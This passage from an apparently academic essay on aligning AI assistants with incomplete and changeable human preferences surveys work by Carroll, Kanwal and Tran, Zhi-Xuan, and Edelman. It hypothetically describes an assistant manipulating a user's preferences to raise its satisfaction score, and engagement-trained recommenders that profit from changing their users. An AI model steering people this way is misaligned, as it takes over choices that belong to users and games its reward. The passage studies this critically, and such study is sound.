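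The paper proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, that forbids this pattern. Under this axiom, a person should prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. When preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, the standard axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which one she prefers. The paper explores giving up Independence. An assistant that relies on averages will recommend job E over the coin toss, although it can't tell the woman that job E is better than either job she might get from the toss.

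### Making people easier to satisfy

Someone with incomplete preferences is also easy to steer. Suppose job D is no longer available, and the woman currently leans towards a weight of 0.4, at which job B is worth 6.4 to her and job A only 5. The assistant could recommend job B. Or it could keep praising high salaries until she settles on a weight of 0.7, and then recommend job A, which would be worth 6.5 to her at that weight. An assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction at the end would learn to do the second.

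She might not object, since she said she would accept either weight. But the assistant would have made a decision that was hers to make, and made it because that choice raised its score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly warn about AI systems that steer people into particular careers because their programming treats those careers as best.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally model this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Instead of the fixed reward function of a standard model, they give the person a cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The machine's actions can change this state as well as the world. If some policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the machine can safely follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues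 call the situation normatively ambiguous, because someone has to decide which reward function counts.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. A system that adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them will expose him if it has more than two rounds to do so. They argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning on engagement have a similar objective, because they count each click at the time the user makes it. Such a system may therefore gain by changing its users as well as by finding what they already like.

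Carroll and colleagues point out that recording what a person wants at the start and keeping to it can lock in preferences the person would otherwise have outgrown. If a therapy chatbot learns its objective from a user while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may go on encouraging them, even if he would later have questioned them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, and he wants his assistant to motivate him. The assistant could do so, but he would hate the life once he had it and wish he had not been influenced.

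The numbers in Bob's case don't show that influencing him is wrong, because they would equally fit a man who hates exercise until a friend gets him into the habit, after which he loves it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that changing the story in this way can make the same influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right objective.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for a machine whose user can change. Each one either risked encouraging undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. For example, one rule allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would often select it. The range of weights has a similar drawback, since it gives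 no advice about jobs A and B. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems will inevitably affect what people want, and they propose limits on how. They divide a person's preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to her identity, and abstract values. The machine tries to improve her well-being as far as it can estimate it, subject to five constraints:

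1. It must not cause too much conflict between these layers, such as by encouraging her to earn money for her family in a way that damages her family life.
2. She should still endorse what happened when she looks back at the end.
3. It may shift her preferences only by a limited amount, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
4. It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
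5. The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The last constraint is useful for someone with no definite end. The assistant could look for a job with a short notice period, or ask an employer to hold an offer open, without first working out how much she values pay. But if the assistant has talked her into a weight of 0.7, she may pass the test of looking back because she now approves of job A. The constraint on how far the assistant may shift her preferences therefore has to prevent that kind of persuasion.

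To apply this constraint, designers compare her average preferences at each point in time with what they would have been under the baseline. They then limit both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps. Suppose her weight would have stayed at 0.4 without the assistant, but rises to 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 over three months with it. The gaps are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, which add up to 0.3. If the largest permitted gap were 0.1, the assistant would break the limit in the third month.

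Kanwal and Tran describe the cap on each gap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the change. An assistant could cause the full permitted change in a single conversation. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant that tossed a coin to decide whether to push her weight up or down by 0.2 would seem to have no influence. Designers could fix both problems by measuring monthly changes and looking at each possible outcome separately.

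Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran accept that "no intervention" is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, since helping her may require changing them. They leave open the baseline, the size of the limits and how to measure preferences, and say that these choices depend partly on moral judgements. Their model also aims at the person's "true experienced well-being". If her well-being is indeterminate, the constraints may protect her from manipulation, but the assistant still has no definite quantity to estimate.

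Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that giving the machine incomplete preferences of its own could also reduce its incentive to influence people. An assistant that adds up its rewards across every request may benefit from persuading its user to make easier requests. They propose that it should rank two outcomes only when both involve the same sequence of requests. If the woman asked for sociable jobs, the assistant would then prefer a good search for them to a bad one, but it would have no reason to talk her into asking for well-paid jobs instead. They say it is still unclear how to build this into AI systems at scale.

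### Judging an assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers should judge each AI system by standards that suit its role, rather than use a person's preferences as the target for a general assistant. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. The woman's preferences would still be evidence of how to help her, but they would no longer be the standard for whether the assistant behaved rightly.

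In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it won't help her harm others. They argue that developers already train models towards such standards. When people compare two answers during training, they often judge which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which they would personally enjoy.

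The main advantage of this proposal is that an assistant can meet the standard even if the woman has no definite end. It can tell her to drop job B when job D arrives, explain what the choice between jobs A and D depends on, and leave that choice to her, all without inventing a weight.

But "a good assistant" may be as indefinite as "a happy life". In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse if she asks for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that someone's values can take priority over her immediate requests, but also that an assistant should respect her autonomy. Sensible people could disagree about which matters more here. The proposal therefore moves some of the indefiniteness from the person to the role. That is still an improvement, because people can discuss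 and settle the standards for a role in advance, as they do for doctors and lawyers, but they can't do the same for what Alice will want.

Someone then has to set the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate them. Where these people haven't agreed, developers could use the standards they think these people would agree to. This helps with cases nobody foresaw, but it gives a lot of power to whoever works out what people would agree to, which in practice will often be the company selling the assistant. A company that earns more when users keep returning has a reason to define helpfulness in a way that encourages them to return. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that companies respond to such incentives, and they argue that fair agreement will also require new political and economic institutions. For now, their proposal is less clear about who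 will set the standards in practice than about who should.

### Recording what people value

Another proposal is to keep learning from individuals but record more than their preferences. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a preference ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. Written principles can be too vague. An instruction to be helpful, for example, doesn't specify how to treat a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The paper calls for "thick" models of value, which set out what can count as a value and how values support one another.

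Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had already tested a method of this kind. They adopt the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for reconnecting with an old friend may want a place that is open and feels intimate. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it is part of what she cares about in the friendship. So they look for final ends in particular choices, without first asking people to define happiness.

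It works as follows:

1. A language model interviews each participant about how an AI system should respond to a difficult request.
2. The participant's answers become a "values card" describing what to pay attention to in that situation.
3. Participants compare pairs of values and say which is wiser in that situation.
4. These judgements link the cards into a "moral graph", which shows which values people consider wisest in each situation.

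Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. In one, a Christian girl who was considering an abortion asked what she should do. According to Edelman and colleagues, some people initially wanted the system to tell her not to have one because of the Bible. On reflection, they paid attention to things like whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not judged their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had themselves sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top although nobody had named them as experts.

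These results suggest that people with opposing views can accept the method, which matters if they have to share an AI system. But as with Blair and colleagues' dialogue, the interview may have formed some of the values it recorded. Participants said they left with a better idea of what was important to them. Edelman and colleagues criticise methods based on ordinary text because it is hard to distinguish what users want from what they accepted after a model suggested it. The same problem can arise when a language model conducts the interview. Edelman and colleagues say it is an open question how to distinguish genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation.

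A more serious objection is that a rule about what counts as a value can exclude some final ends. Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which constrains the form of a sentence but not what someone can say with it. For a devout participant, however, obeying scripture may itself be a final end. If the process records only a wish that the girl should have wise mentors, it has replaced that end with one that more people can accept, following a standard the designers set before any participant spoke.

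The graph would also give the woman limited help in choosing a job. It might show that most people consider being there for one's family wiser than getting ahead, but it wouldn't show how much pay she should give up. She may find other people's judgements of what is wise worth considering, but they aren't evidence of her own end. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for future work, so their trial doesn't show whether such a model would serve anyone better. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models in general as still mostly theoretical.

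### When the methods stop agreeing

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goals, has raised a problem for every way of learning values. In ordinary life, what people say they want, what they choose and what they later regret often agree, so it may not matter much which of them a learner relies on. In unfamiliar situations, they may disagree. He compares this to a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, where you can use either a barometer or a thermometer to tell which kind of day it is. If the town starts to have rainstorms, the two instruments may no longer agree.

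A powerful AI system could put people in conditions they have never faced, and they might want it to, for example by ending poverty. Suppose a woman no longer needs to earn a living. She may say she wants to spend her time with friends, but choose to spend it on an absorbing online game and never regret it. An idealised version of her, such as Yudkowsky's extrapolated one, might want something else. If people relied on words, choices and lack of regret only because the three used to agree, asking which of them to trust in her case won't help.

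Armstrong concludes that a learner needs a theory of what human values are, so that it can tell which method to follow when methods diverge. But if the woman's end is indefinite, a theory that always gave one answer would be wrong about her. A correct theory would sometimes give a range, as she did for the weight she puts on pay. A rule for choosing between methods would also need to specify what the assistant may do while the range stays open. For instance, the rule could allow the assistant to let her try the game for a month, but not to sell her house to pay for a lifetime of it.
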